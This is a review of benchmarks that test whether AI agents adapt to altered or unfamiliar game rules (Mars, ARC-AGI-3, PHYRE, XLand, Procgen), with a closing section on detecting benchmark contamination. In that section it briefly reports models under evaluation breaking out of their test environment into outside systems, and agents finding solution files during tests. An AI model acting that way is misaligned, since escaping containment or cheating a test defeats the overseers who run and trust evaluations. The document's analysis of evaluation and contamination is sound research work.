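Whether a change in a game is new depends on the agent playing it. Goel and colleagues call something novel to an agent if the agent has never experienced it and can't derive it from what it knows. Even something novel may not affect the agent's task. The height of a lamp may be new to a robot vacuum cleaner, but the robot can clean the floor without knowing it. Turning a map around may confuse an agent that relies on a fixed layout but not one that senses the distance to nearby objects. Goel and colleagues conclude that a fair comparison between agents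 has to account for what each one knows and perceives.

Goel and colleagues tested four agents on a 13-step task, making a pogo stick in a simple crafting world. Two agents had learned the task purely from rewards, over 4 million time steps. The other two were hybrids that planned from a written description of the task and began to learn only when one of their actions failed. All four succeeded every time before the researchers changed anything.

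One change added a chest containing every ingredient. The old plan still worked, so the hybrid agents met no failure and never adapted. Goel and colleagues record that the chest was "not a novelty" for them. The other agents saved about three steps on average, which suggests that they made little use of the chest either. (The formula for this measure would make a saving positive, but the published results show it as negative.)

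When a fence blocked access to the trees, the hybrid agents' success rate fell by about 40 percentage points and recovered within about 70,000 steps. The success rate of the agents that learned purely from rewards fell to zero and took 700,000 to 850,000 steps to recover. Much of the hybrids' advantage may come from the written description, which the other agents didn't have. When the crafting table caught fire, however, the simpler of the two reward-trained agents recovered in about 127,000 steps, half as many as either hybrid needed. This result, from Goel and colleagues' figures, contradicts their statement that the hybrids adapted faster to every change.

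### A survival game with the wrong rules

Language models start with expectations about familiar games, so a tester can skip the training phase and put them directly into an altered version. *Mars* (Tang, Li and colleagues, 2024) does this with Crafter, a two-dimensional survival game similar to Minecraft. The player sees only a small part of a large map, must stay fed and healthy, and tries to complete 22 achievements, from collecting wood to mining a diamond.

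Tang and colleagues change the game's terrain, survival settings and task dependencies, which determine what the player needs for each achievement. Terrain changes may put trees beside sand or make lava safe to walk on. Survival changes may make cows attack or zombies shoot arrows. Dependency changes may make stone yield diamonds when mined, or require two diamonds to make a table or a sapling to drink water. A program checks that every achievement remains possible. It would reject a world where cutting wood requires a wooden pickaxe, because the player needs wood to make one.

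Tang and colleagues told GPT-4 in the prompt that some mechanics differ from Minecraft's, but not which ones. They tested it with four methods. ReAct alternates written reasoning with actions, and Reflexion adds comments on past mistakes. The Skill Library saves plans that worked, and Induction from Reflection also saves rules the model infers from its experience. For comparison, they tested DreamerV3, which learns a game from scratch. The table gives average rewards, with one point for each achievement and small adjustments for gains and losses in health.

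| Agent | Ordinary Crafter | Terrain | Survival | Task dependencies | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, ReAct | 7.7 | 7.4 | 6.4 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| GPT-4, Reflexion | 6.0 | 6.4 | 4.6 | 3.2 | −0.4 |
| GPT-4, Skill Library | 8.0 | 9.5 | 7.9 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| GPT-4, Induction from Reflection | 9.0 | 8.0 | 7.7 | 5.6 | 0.1 |
| DreamerV3, trained in each world | 11.5 | 9.3 | 8.6 | 8.8 | 5.1 |
| DreamerV3, trained only in ordinary Crafter | 11.5 | 5.3 | 6.4 | 3.0 | 1.2 |

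Terrain changes barely hurt GPT-4's performance, but changes to task dependencies hurt it in every setup. With all three kinds of change at once, GPT-4 achieved almost nothing.

The two DreamerV3 rows help separate the difficulty of a world from the effect of having trained in a different one. When the task dependencies changed, DreamerV3 lost 8.5 points if it had trained only in ordinary Crafter but 2.7 if it had trained in the altered world, so most of the loss came from its earlier training. With all three changes, it lost 10.3 points without retraining and 6.4 with it, so that world is evidently harder to learn, at least within the million steps DreamerV3 had.

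Skilled Crafter players also tried the seven altered worlds. After five episodes of learning, they earned rewards of 16 to 18, so the worlds were playable and five episodes could be enough to adapt. The Skill Library and Induction from Reflection also had five episodes. But GPT-4 earned at most 9.0 even in ordinary Crafter, so its low scores in the altered worlds reflect weak play as well as a failure to adapt. It could recall the usual rules, and correctly answered 81% of 72 multiple-choice questions about the game.

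### Where the adaptation failed

Tang and colleagues also gave the ReAct version of GPT-4 the rules of the world. Its reward rose from 1.5 to 4.9 in a world with changed survival settings and task dependencies, but only from 7.7 to 7.9 in ordinary Crafter. This reduced the gap between the two worlds from 6.2 points to 3.0. About half of the original gap therefore came from having to discover the rules, and the rest from having to act on them in what may also be a harder world.

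Supplying the rules of ordinary Crafter had the opposite effect, lowering ReAct's reward from 5.0 to 1.8 when task dependencies were changed. The rules seem to have strengthened assumptions that were wrong in the altered game.

The logs contain failures at each stage of adaptation. In one, GPT-4 kept trying to drink from a lake without having a sapling, noted that nothing had happened, and did not look for the cause. In another, it mined a diamond block and received coal, but recorded the rule that diamond blocks yield diamonds. In a third, it correctly inferred that a table requires two diamonds, then planned to gather more wood for it.

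Memory could preserve such mistakes. In one world, wood came from grass. An agent using the Skill Library planned to cut down a tree, but hit some grass by accident and got wood from it. The library saved the plan to cut down a tree as a success and later returned it for reuse, even though it had never worked.

*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes a later agent that checks its expectations more systematically. A language model predicts whether each action will succeed, and the agent compares the prediction with what happens. The model infers rules from the agent's experience and turns them into short programs. The agent keeps a small set of these programs that corrects as many wrong predictions as possible, and tests new plans against them before it acts. In one Mars world, it tried to mine iron with a stone pickaxe, as in ordinary Crafter, then learned from the failure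 and planned to use an iron pickaxe. Zhou and colleagues report success rates on Mars 16.1% to 51.6% higher than those of earlier methods, and a score at least 61.7% higher, without retraining the language model.

The best evidence on the models of 2026 comes from *Learn2Play Bench* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), a set of 20 text games with hidden rules, some of which contradict common sense. In one game, stealing a colleague's lunch leads to promotion and hard work doesn't. The player repeats each game five or ten times, and in half of the games the characters, objects or layout change between episodes.

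Among the models, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average peak score, 80.1 out of 100, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 76.2. The best human result was 84.3, and the top three human results averaged 79.1. Li and colleagues selected these players by their peak scores, which favours the humans in this comparison. Averaged over all episodes, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.0 and the top human result was 53.5.

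The learning gain compares the last two or three episodes with the first two or three. The model Kimi K3 gained 0.3 points with no memory of earlier episodes and 16.9 points with a full record of them in its prompt. Methods that condensed the record into lessons or procedures did worse than the full record with this model. Li and colleagues think that a summary can preserve an early misunderstanding, while a full record lets the model reconsider it. In one game about making gems, an agent running on Claude Opus 5 saw a single combination fail and wrote itself a rule against many others, including one that would have worked.

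Weaker models sometimes repeated actions that had stopped working, as the agent with the yellow key might. Others learned a rule but planned poorly with it. In a game about a haunted inn, one agent learned which rooms were safe for which guests, but filled them in a way that left a later guest with nowhere to stay.

### Games with no familiar version

*ARC-AGI-3* uses games whose rules are not explained, played on a grid of coloured cells with a few keys or a cursor. These games have no ordinary version, so there is no gap to measure between default and variant performance. Human performance serves as the baseline instead.

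ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, required every game to differ from existing video games and from its other games. Its developers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also left out words, numbers and recognisable objects such as keys, so that players would need little beyond basic ideas about objects, space and movement.

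Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level. ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that each game passed this test, not that a typical person would finish them all.

The score rewards efficiency as well as completion. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions, an agent that takes 20 gets (10/20)², or 25%, of the credit. Later levels count for more, and in a game with five levels the first contributes a fifteenth of the total. An agent could score 0.5% overall by completing the first level at human speed in about one game out of 13 and failing everything else.

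Scores on the semi-private games, which ARC Prize doesn't publish, rose quickly during 2026. The March figure in the table comes from the April revision of the paper. The others come from ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, *Claude Opus 5* (2026) and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

| Date in 2026 | Model | Harness | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50 |
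| May | GPT-5.5 | Standard | 0.43 |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.16 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7 |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9 |

These scores measure how well a model discovers unfamiliar mechanics, but they don't measure how readily it gives up a familiar rule, because none of the games has one. Mars and the lunch-stealing game test that more directly.

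### One model, two harnesses

The harness is the software that shows the model each state of the game, passes on its moves and controls what it can remember. In March, ARC Prize refused to use specially built harnesses for official scores, arguing that such scores measure the designers' insight. One such harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another.

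A plain harness can also distort the result. OpenAI reported in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. The model could keep brief notes but had to interpret the game afresh each turn. When OpenAI preserved the reasoning and summarized older moves instead of dropping them, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48%. The human score is well below 100% because unfinished levels earn nothing and levels finished slowly earn little.

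Neither setting gives the model any information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet accepts general settings open to every customer but rules out software made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now reports scores from two harnesses. In the standard one, the model decides what to write in its notes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the model's private reasoning and condenses long histories.

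On the standard harness, an agent can fail because it never understood a mechanic, or because it understood the mechanic and then lost track of it. Astra scored 99.9% with the adapter, which suggests that most of its failures on the standard harness came from losing track. Keeping good notes was an auxiliary demand, as tracking memory cells was in Brainfuck. ARC Prize considers this a reasonable demand on a generally intelligent system, but failing to meet it is weak evidence that the system can't infer a new rule.

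Better memory might also have raised the very low scores from the spring, though GPT-5.6 Sol's 38.3% suggests that memory wasn't the only obstacle for earlier models.

It is less clear how the adapter helped. With reasoning switched off, Astra still scored 96.7%, compared with 35.2% on the standard harness. That setting should have left little private reasoning to preserve, so the handling of the game's history may have mattered more.

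Scores from the standard harness are safer for comparing models. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only the lower score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness. The rest of the apparent improvement came from changing how the model's memory worked.

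Results with the adapter better show what Astra can do when it retains its earlier reasoning, as human players do. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected that AI systems able to solve the games would still need much more exploration than people.

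## How do tests hold out whole classes of generated obstacles?

In NovGrid, Balloch and colleagues changed what a key did after their agent had learned the old rule. A tester who controls the training can instead leave out one kind of obstacle, then see how the agent handles that obstacle when it first appears. The agent still needs many training levels with the other kinds, usually more than anyone could draw by hand, so researchers generate them with a program.

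### Levels made by a program

In procedural generation, a program builds each level from a few parameters, such as the size of the board, and a seed, a number that fixes every random choice, so the same seed and parameters always produce the same level. *Obstacle Tower* (Juliani, Khalifa and colleagues, 2019) generates the floors of a 3D tower that a player must climb before time runs out. The program first sets the order of events on a floor, such as fetching a key, solving a puzzle and unlocking a door to reach the stairs. It then arranges rooms on a grid to suit that order and fills each room using templates.

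A generator like this can supply a new level for every attempt. But it uses only the kinds of obstacles its programmer included, and an agent that trains for long enough may meet them all. How new a test level is to the agent therefore depends on how the tester divides the generator's output between training and testing.

### Four splits of the same four obstacles

Suppose a generator makes grid levels with four kinds of obstacle: walls, locked doors that need a key from elsewhere on the board, blocks that slide back and forth across a corridor, and one-way gates. The tester can split the levels in four ways.

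| Split | Training levels | Test levels | What is new to the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seeds | All four obstacles, seeds 1 to 500 | All four obstacles, other seeds | The layout |
| Parameters outside the trained range | Walls one to four cells long | Walls eight cells long | The length of the wall |
| New combinations | Doors and moving blocks on separate boards | A door and a moving block on one board | The pairing |
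| Held-out class | Walls, doors and moving blocks | One-way gates | The whole kind of obstacle |

An agent could store one detour for each obstacle it trained on. At a wall, it would step aside, pass and step back. At a locked door, it would fetch the key and return, and at a moving block, it would wait for the corridor to clear.

These detours still work when new seeds change the coordinates, and the agent may score close to 100%. On longer walls, the agent succeeds if it stored the detour as "step aside until the way is clear", but not if it stored it as "step aside up to four cells". On a board with a door and a moving block, it can often use one detour after the other, but it may fail if the block keeps sliding over the key. It has no detour made for a one-way gate.

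Researchers also test new combinations of known elements other than obstacles. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes training agents in many generated environments with many partners or opponents, then testing them on pairings of environment and co-player they haven't encountered.

### Does the gate need a new solution?

An agent can sometimes handle an unfamiliar gate with a detour it already knows. If it reaches the gate from the closed side and another corridor leads to the goal, it can treat the gate as a wall and go around. A tester who counted that success as adaptation would be crediting the agent for recall.

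In a better level, the gate opens into a walled pocket on the straight line to the goal. In training, the agent could always leave an open cell the way it came in. Here it walks through the gate, finds the pocket closed, and can't get back out. To reach the goal, it must avoid an open cell, which the walls, doors and moving blocks in training never required.

The tester can check this in the simulator by running every stored detour on every gate level and discarding the levels that any of them solves. A search program then confirms that each remaining level has a solution. Gamage and colleagues chose their pairs of tasks in *NovPhy* with the same aim.

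Two further comparisons help explain a failure at gates. The first tests the agent on ordinary walls drawn to look like gates. If it fails there, it has trouble with how the walls look, so its failure at real gates may have nothing to do with planning. The second tests another agent whose training included gates. If that agent also fails, the gates may be too hard.

The tester also has to describe the gate or allow several attempts, because otherwise even a perfect planner could walk into the pocket on the first attempt.

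### New seeds in Procgen

*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2019) measured how many training levels an agent needs before it can handle levels generated from new seeds. Its benchmark, Procgen, has 16 simple video games with generated levels. For each game, the researchers built training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels, trained agents on them with PPO for 200 million steps, and tested the agents on other levels from the same generator.

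In almost every game, agents with small training sets did much better on the levels they had trained on than on new ones. Closing this gap took as many as 10,000 training levels. In many games, once the training set was large enough, adding more levels also improved the score on the training levels. A larger set should have been harder for an agent that stored each level separately, so the improvement suggests the agents were learning something the levels had in common.

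Another experiment shows how misleading training scores can be. Cobbe and colleagues had an agent play a fixed sequence of levels, moving to the next whenever it completed one and starting again when it failed. The agent became competent at the first several levels in most games. When the researchers put the levels in random order, they found that it had learned almost nothing that applied to the game in general.

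They recommend a standard test with 500 training levels, near the point where agents begin to cope with new ones, or 200 in easy mode. Under this protocol, *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) still reports significant gaps between training and test performance for methods such as PPO in all 16 games. These gaps depend partly on the number of training levels, so a tester can widen or narrow them by changing that number. In *Leveraging weights signals* (2025), researchers deliberately trained each grid-world agent on a single environment and tested it on 1,000 others, because they wanted agents with widely varying scores on new levels, including some that scored zero.

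An agent can't solve new Procgen levels by repeating remembered sequences of moves, but it could still solve them with stored templates, as it could other new items that follow the old rules. The agent with one stored detour per obstacle would also score as well on new levels as on its training levels.

### New appearances and new numbers

Juliani and colleagues defined two splits for the tower. For "weak generalization", the agent trains on 100 seeds and plays five new towers. "Strong generalization" adds a visual theme the agent has never seen, with different textures, colours and shapes. The table gives the average number of floors completed in the first version of the game, which had 25 floors. Rainbow, like PPO, is a method of learning from rewards.

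| Player | One fixed tower | New seeds | New seeds and new theme |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, trained on one tower | 5.0 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| PPO, trained on 100 towers | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on one tower | 7.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Rainbow, trained on 100 towers | 4.8 | 3.4 | 0.8 |
| People, after five minutes of practice | 15.2 | 15.6 | 9.3 |

Locked doors first appear on floor 5, and none of the agents that trained on 100 towers learned to deal with them. The Rainbow agent that trained on one tower got past the locked doors in that tower, probably because it had memorized the way to the key and the door, as Juliani and colleagues suggest. It averaged one floor on new towers.

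The better Rainbow agent's score fell from 3.4 floors to 0.8 with the new theme, and people also did worse. A locked door works exactly as it did in the old themes, so the agent's lower score shows that it had trouble recognising things. It doesn't show whether the agent could work out how to pass an unfamiliar obstacle.

Agents soon improved at Obstacle Tower. According to *Obstacle Tower Without Human Demonstrations* (2020), the winner of a public competition reached floor 19.4 on average and the runner-up reached floor 16, while people reached about floor 15. The top four entries all learned partly from human demonstrations, which could have shown them the detour needed to get past a locked door.

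In *Learning to Generalize with Object-centric Agents*, Stanić, Tang and colleagues (2022) tested changes in objects' appearance separately from changes in their number in Crafter, the survival game that *Mars* later adapted. They gave trees, cows, zombies and other common objects four versions each, which differed in colour. An agent trained with PPO on only the first version scored 10.5 with that version and 7.3 with only the other three. When each of those three made up 16% of the objects in training, the agent's score did not fall. At 4% each, it fell from 10.1 to 9.1, and at 1% each it fell as much as if the agent had never seen them.

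In the other set of variants, the objects looked the same but their numbers changed, which tests agents on parameters outside their training range. An agent trained in a world with plentiful resources and few enemies scored 14.6 in that world and 3.0 in one with scarce resources and many enemies. The second world had 52 trees instead of 764, and 60 zombies instead of 3.

Much of that fall may have occurred because the harsh world is harder, and Stanić and colleagues did not train an agent there for comparison. They did train agents in ordinary Crafter, and these scored about 10.3 there, compared with 8.8 for an agent trained in the easy world. Training in a different world therefore accounts for only about 1.5 points of the easy-world agent's 4.3-point drop from 13.1. Agents trained in ordinary Crafter scored slightly higher when they moved to the easy world, but still below agents trained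 there, so unfamiliar conditions can hurt performance even when the score rises.

### New templates in PHYRE

*PHYRE* (Bakhtin, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2019) held out something closer to a class. Its physics puzzles take place in a two-dimensional simulated world. The player places one ball, or two in the harder version, and lets the simulation run. The goal might be to get a green ball to touch a blue wall for three seconds. Each version has 25 templates, and each template produces 100 puzzles with the same goal but different starting positions.

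In the within-template test, the agent trains on some puzzles from every template and is tested on the rest. In the cross-template test, it trains on 20 templates and is tested on the other five. With one ball, a neural network called DQN, which predicts whether an action will work, solved 81.4% of puzzles from known templates within ten attempts, but only 34.5% from new ones. With two balls, it solved 74.9% and 22.4%, respectively.

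Bakhtin and colleagues also tested an agent that comes close to pure recall. It tries many random placements on the training puzzles, ranks them by how many puzzles each one solves, and repeats them in that order on new templates without looking at the puzzle. The table shows the percentage of puzzles from new templates that each agent solved within ten attempts.

| Agent | One ball | Two balls |
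|---|---|---|
| Random placement | 6.8 | 2.2 |
| Stored placements | 15.2 | 1.9 |
| DQN | 34.5 | 22.4 |
| Stored placements, updated during the test | 20.1 | 3.8 |
| DQN, updated during the test | 58.2 | 41.6 |

With one ball, stored placements solved about 15% of the puzzles, so old solutions sometimes worked on new templates. With two balls, stored placements did no better than chance, so they can't explain DQN's 22.4%. DQN may have learned something about how objects fall and collide, or stored more flexible patterns, such as dropping a ball beside the object that has to move.

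The agents in the last two rows kept learning from each test puzzle before they went on to the next. Each new template had 100 puzzles, so the held-out class was new to these agents only for the first few. Their scores therefore measure how quickly an agent learns a new class.

Bakhtin and colleagues' main measure, AUCCESS, gives higher scores to agents that need fewer attempts. If *s<sub>k</sub>* is the percentage of puzzles solved within *k* attempts, AUCCESS is the weighted average of *s*<sub>1</sub> to *s*<sub>100</sub>, with weights log(*k* + 1) − log(*k*). An agent that solves every puzzle on its first attempt scores 100%, and one that solves every puzzle on its tenth scores 1 − log 10 / log 101, or about 50%.

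On this measure, the updated DQN scored 56.2% on new one-ball templates in 2019. *Benchmarks for Physical Reasoning AI* (2023), a review of the field, gives 56% as the best result on new templates. By then, agents could solve puzzles from known templates in very few attempts, but often needed ten or more for puzzles from new ones.

### Held-out games in XLand

*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) describes XLand, a system that generates games as well as levels. XLand builds 3D worlds from floor tiles and ramps and fills them with movable objects. It makes each player's goal by joining simple conditions, such as holding a yellow sphere or being near an opponent, with "and", "or" and "not". For example, in hide and seek, one player's goal is to see the other, whose goal is not to be seen.

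Stooke and colleagues kept 11,746 test tasks out of training. They made these by combining each of 1,678 pairs of world and game with seven different co-players. They used validation tasks to steer the training, and these contained no world or game within a fixed distance of the test set. They also kept 42 handmade tasks out of training, including hide and seek and capture the flag.

The final agent earned some reward in 95% of the test tasks. Stooke and colleagues inspected the rest and found that a person couldn't have solved them either. Some required the agent to make an opponent hold an object. Earning some reward is a low bar, since the agent only has to be in the right position for a moment during a two-minute game. On the handmade tasks, the agent met its goal for an average of 585 out of 900 time steps.

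Most of this evidence is about new combinations of conditions. A test game can combine conditions in a way the agent hasn't met, but the conditions come from the same list of about 200 that the training games use. The agent had never played capture the flag, for example, but it was presumably familiar with putting a cube on a coloured floor.

One handmade task comes closer to a held-out class. The agent had to reach a pyramid on an upper floor that had no ramp, a situation the training generator could not produce. The agent looked around, then began throwing objects. When a slab landed against the upper floor, the agent used a gadget to freeze it in place and walked up it to the pyramid.

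Stooke and colleagues suggest that the agent may have thrown objects because it was looking for a hidden ramp, or because it had a general habit of disturbing its surroundings when it didn't know what to do. A single episode can't show which explanation is right. A tester could build many worlds without ramps and compare the agent with one that throws objects at random and walks up anything that happens to form a slope.

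*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) tested AdA, a later agent, on 30 handmade tasks that were not in its training, with several attempts at each. On most tasks, both AdA and the human players improved with practice, and AdA improved at least as steeply, especially in the early attempts.

### The choice of class and rotation

A tester who holds out only one class may get a result that applies only to that class. The invented figures below show how an agent with stored detours might do on the four-obstacle grid if the tester trained it four times and left out a different obstacle each time.

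| Obstacle left out of training | Success on that obstacle (%) |
|---|---|
| Moving block | 80 |
| Wall | 65 |
| One-way gate | 10 |
| Locked door | 5 |

An agent that has learned to go round walls can often go round a moving block, so a tester who held out only the block would report 80% and might conclude that the agent adapts well. A tester who held out only the door might conclude the opposite. Holding out each class in turn gives an average of 40%, and the separate results show which obstacles have something in common.

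Bakhtin and colleagues rotate the held-out templates in PHYRE by repeating every test with ten different divisions of the templates. Across the ten, DQN's AUCCESS on new templates averaged 36.8%, with a standard deviation of 9.7 points, compared with 1.1 points for new puzzles from known templates. Random placement also varied more on new templates, with a standard deviation of 5.0 points compared with 0.5, so some held-out sets were easier than others. A researcher who used a single division could have credited the agent for a high score that came from easy templates.

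The designer also decides how broad a class is. *Phy-Q as a measure for physical reasoning intelligence* (2021) sorts 75 templates into 15 physical scenarios, such as rolling, clearing a path or acting at the right time. If the designer holds out one rolling template, the agent can still practise rolling on the others. Holding out the whole rolling scenario removes that practice, which makes the test stricter.

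Even with rotation, every class comes from one designer's list, and all the obstacles on it may share a feature that the designer didn't think to vary. Developers can also adjust an agent until it does well in every rotation, and then no class is really held out. Bakhtin and colleagues guard against this by asking researchers to tune their agents on separate validation puzzles. A stricter tester could keep one class secret until the agent is final.

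Training takes most of the time, since each rotation needs a new agent. A standard Procgen run took about 24 hours on one graphics processor for a single game, so rotating four classes would take about four days. Making the classes now takes less work. *PlayTrain* (2026) lets a researcher describe a game in a few sentences, and a language model writes it and can then produce variants for testing. Automatic checks confirm that an agent can train on the result, but someone may still have to play the game to check whether it matches the description.

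### Knowing what the agent trained on

In all these experiments, the researchers chose the levels on which they trained the agents, so they knew which obstacles were new. But general-purpose models have already been trained by others. *DeepPHY* (2025) gave PHYRE's one-ball puzzles to models that work with images and text. Its researchers had not trained these models, so they had no set of known templates to compare with the new ones. They merged the two test sets into one of 1,000 puzzles.

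The scores from 2019 to 2023 are a poor guide to the models of 2025 and 2026, and repeating the same split on a newer model wouldn't be enough to update them. PHYRE's code and a playable version have been online since 2019, so a newer model may have trained on them or on other puzzles that work the same way. To hold out a class of obstacles, the tester has to control the training set or know what is in it. If the developer keeps the training set secret, an outside tester can invent an obstacle, such as a one-way gate, but can't tell whether the model has already trained on one like it.

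## How can contamination be checked when the training data are secret?

When the training data are secret, testers have to infer what a model trained on from its behavior. The usual checks look for contamination, which means that the model has information about a test that it didn't get by using the ability being tested. Some checks can show almost beyond doubt that a model trained on a particular set of published questions, but none can rule this out. Researchers also designed most of them to detect exposure to questions, not to rules.

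### Five kinds of contamination

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks into five kinds by when the model receives the information and what the information is about. Four kinds occur during training, and the fifth occurs during the test. The table applies this scheme to an invented test with one-way gates.

| Kind | What reaches the model | Example | What closes the route |
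|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test item, in any wording | The training data contain the test's boards and their solutions | Keeping the items private or removing them from the training data |
| Derivative | The source of the item | The tester adapted the boards from a puzzle book that is in the training data | Checking where the items come from, or combining several sources |
| Temporal | A later outcome | The test asks which strategy will win most often once a popular game adds gates, and the model trained after that happened | Asking only about outcomes unknown at the end of training |
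| Distributional | The general pattern | The boards are new, but the training data contain thousands of other gate puzzles | Comparing scores on original, rewritten and newly generated items |
| Acquired | The answer, during the test | The agent finds a file of solutions on the test computer or online | Removing such files, isolating the computer and reviewing what the agent did |

A private test set closes only the first route. The puzzle book, the results from the popular game and other people's gate puzzles are public, so a model can train on them even if the tester never publishes a board. An agent can also find a file of solutions on the test computer, even if the test is private. Isolation can fail too. In July 2026, models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and into outside systems.

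Distributional contamination matters most for altered-rule tests. Angulo and colleagues point out that the first three kinds of contamination inflate a score, while distributional contamination changes what the score measures. A model that has practised on thousands of gates may solve a new board with a stored template, so its score would measure recall even though the rule seems unusual to the tester. Spiesberger and colleagues found a similar effect. Training on reworded versions of half a benchmark raised scores on the other half.

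Whether earlier exposure counts as contamination depends on what the tester claims to measure. Exposure to the definition of base 9 undermines a claim that a model can adapt to a rule absent from its training data, but not a claim that it has a general method of addition.

### Leaks through a chat interface

Testers can also leak private items to a model's developer by using them. Balloccu, Schmidtová and colleagues (2024), in *Leak, Cheat, Repeat*, examined 212 papers that had tested GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 in the year after ChatGPT's release. The researchers behind 90 of those papers had used the web interface. OpenAI's policy allowed it to train on what people typed there unless they opted out, but not on material sent through its API.

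Balloccu and colleagues estimate that these 90 papers exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 datasets. OpenAI could have trained on all of them, but nobody outside the company knows how many it used. The estimate may be too high, because they assumed that researchers had entered a whole dataset unless the researchers reported using only part of it.

Such conversations are hard to filter out of later training data because researchers often surround test items with instructions or reword them. Altered-rule tests are more vulnerable than most because their prompts usually state the rule. A later model trained on one of these conversations will have been exposed to the rule, even if the tester then writes new items.

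### What each check needs

Some of the checks require the probability that the model gives to each token, but many commercial models return only text.

| Check | Access needed | Sign of contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a test item | Ordinary prompts | The model supplies text it could not have worked out |
| Order of the items | Probabilities and the published order | The model finds the published order more probable than shuffled ones |
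| Likelihood of each item | Probabilities | The model finds the test items unusually probable |
| Comparison with a reference | Usually probabilities, plus another model or unseen items | The test items stand out more than the reference predicts |
| Rewritten items | Ordinary prompts | Accuracy falls on equivalent items |
| Items dated after the cutoff | Ordinary prompts and a reliable cutoff date | Accuracy falls on later items |
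| Markers | Ordinary prompts, and a marker added before publication | The model reproduces the marker |

A tester can give the model the opening words of a test item and ask it to continue. If the model reproduces the rest of a long and distinctive passage word for word, it almost certainly trained on that passage. The tester can also hide one of the wrong options in a multiple-choice question and ask the model to supply it, because the question alone rarely determines what that option was.

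When a model fails to complete the item, the result is much weaker evidence about its training data than a success would be. Balloccu and colleagues note that some developers block replies that closely match the training data. Training on an item can also raise a model's score without enabling it to recite the text.

### The order test

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, test for contamination using the order of a benchmark's questions. If that order is arbitrary, a model should not systematically assign it a higher probability than a shuffled order unless it trained on the file and learned which question follows which.

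The tester joins the questions in their published order into one text, measures the probability the model assigns to it, and repeats this with the questions shuffled. If *k* of *m* shuffled versions are more probable than the published one, the p-value is (*k* + 1)/(*m* + 1). This is the probability that the published order would rank at least as high if the model had never trained on the file.

Suppose the tester tries 19 shuffles and finds one more probable than the published order. The p-value is 2/20, or 0.10, which is weak evidence. If none is more probable, the p-value is 1/20, or 0.05, the lowest possible with 19 shuffles. To reach 0.001, the tester would need at least 999 shuffles.

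A second version of the test avoids this limit by dividing the file into groups of consecutive questions. For each group, the tester takes the log-probability of the published order and subtracts the average for the shuffled orders. For example, if five groups gave differences of 3, 1, 4, 2 and 5, the average would be 3, with a standard error of about 0.71. A *t*-test of whether the true average is above zero would give a p-value of about 0.007.

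To measure the test's sensitivity, Oren and colleagues trained a small language model on data that included ten sets of test questions. Each set was limited to around 1,000 questions and appeared between 1 and 100 times. The test detected every set that appeared at least ten times and sometimes detected one that appeared only twice. When they applied it to four public models, they found little sign of widespread contamination.

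*MEGAVERSE* (2023) reached a different result with other models and datasets. Using a strict threshold of 0.001, it reported contamination in every model it tested except the base version of Gemma. One of the datasets was XQuAD, which asks several questions about each passage. If the published file keeps those questions together, even a model that wasn't trained on it may assign that order a higher probability, because each question helps predict the next. But grouping alone wouldn't easily explain why the test flagged the instruction-tuned version of Gemma and not the base version.

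Oren and colleagues avoided the problem in their own experiment by shuffling the questions before training. Anyone who writes an altered-rule test can likewise shuffle its items before publishing it. Even then, the order test can miss items that reached the training data separately or in a different order.

### Likelihoods, rewrites, dates and markers

Likelihood scores can be used to check a single item. A model tends to assign higher probability to text from its training data than to similar text it hasn't seen, but it also assigns high probability to text that is easy to predict. A model that can add in base 9 should assign high probability to "27 + 62 = 100" whether or not it has seen that sum before, so a high likelihood can't show whether the model memorized the answer or can work it out.

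A model can assign a high probability to text it wasn't trained on if the text is easy to predict. To help account for this, the tester can check whether a similar reference model that wasn't trained on the item assigns it an equally high probability, or compare the test items with items of the same kind that the tested model wasn't trained on. But if the training data are secret, the tester may not know what the reference model was trained on either.

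Testers can also check for contamination by rewriting the test items, which doesn't require access to the model's probabilities. Wu and colleagues published the sum 27 + 62 in base 9, so a newer model could have memorized the answer, 100. It would have to calculate the answer to 37 + 62 in the same base, which is 110. If it gets many published sums right but fails on similar new ones, it probably recalled some of the published answers. Angulo and colleagues recommend choosing the kinds of rewriting before scoring the model, to guard against picking whichever rewrites produce the preferred result. They also recommend reporting the difference between the scores on the original and rewritten items with its margin of error.

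Another approach is to test the model on items written after its training cutoff, the date of its newest training data. A sharp fall in accuracy on these items suggests the model recalled some of the earlier answers, provided the later items aren't harder. But developers report their own cutoffs, and outsiders can't verify them. An agent with web access can also look up items that appeared after its cutoff.

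A newly written problem can still use an old rule. The recent laws in *SciGame* protected better against contamination than new base-9 sums would, because the relations themselves were new.

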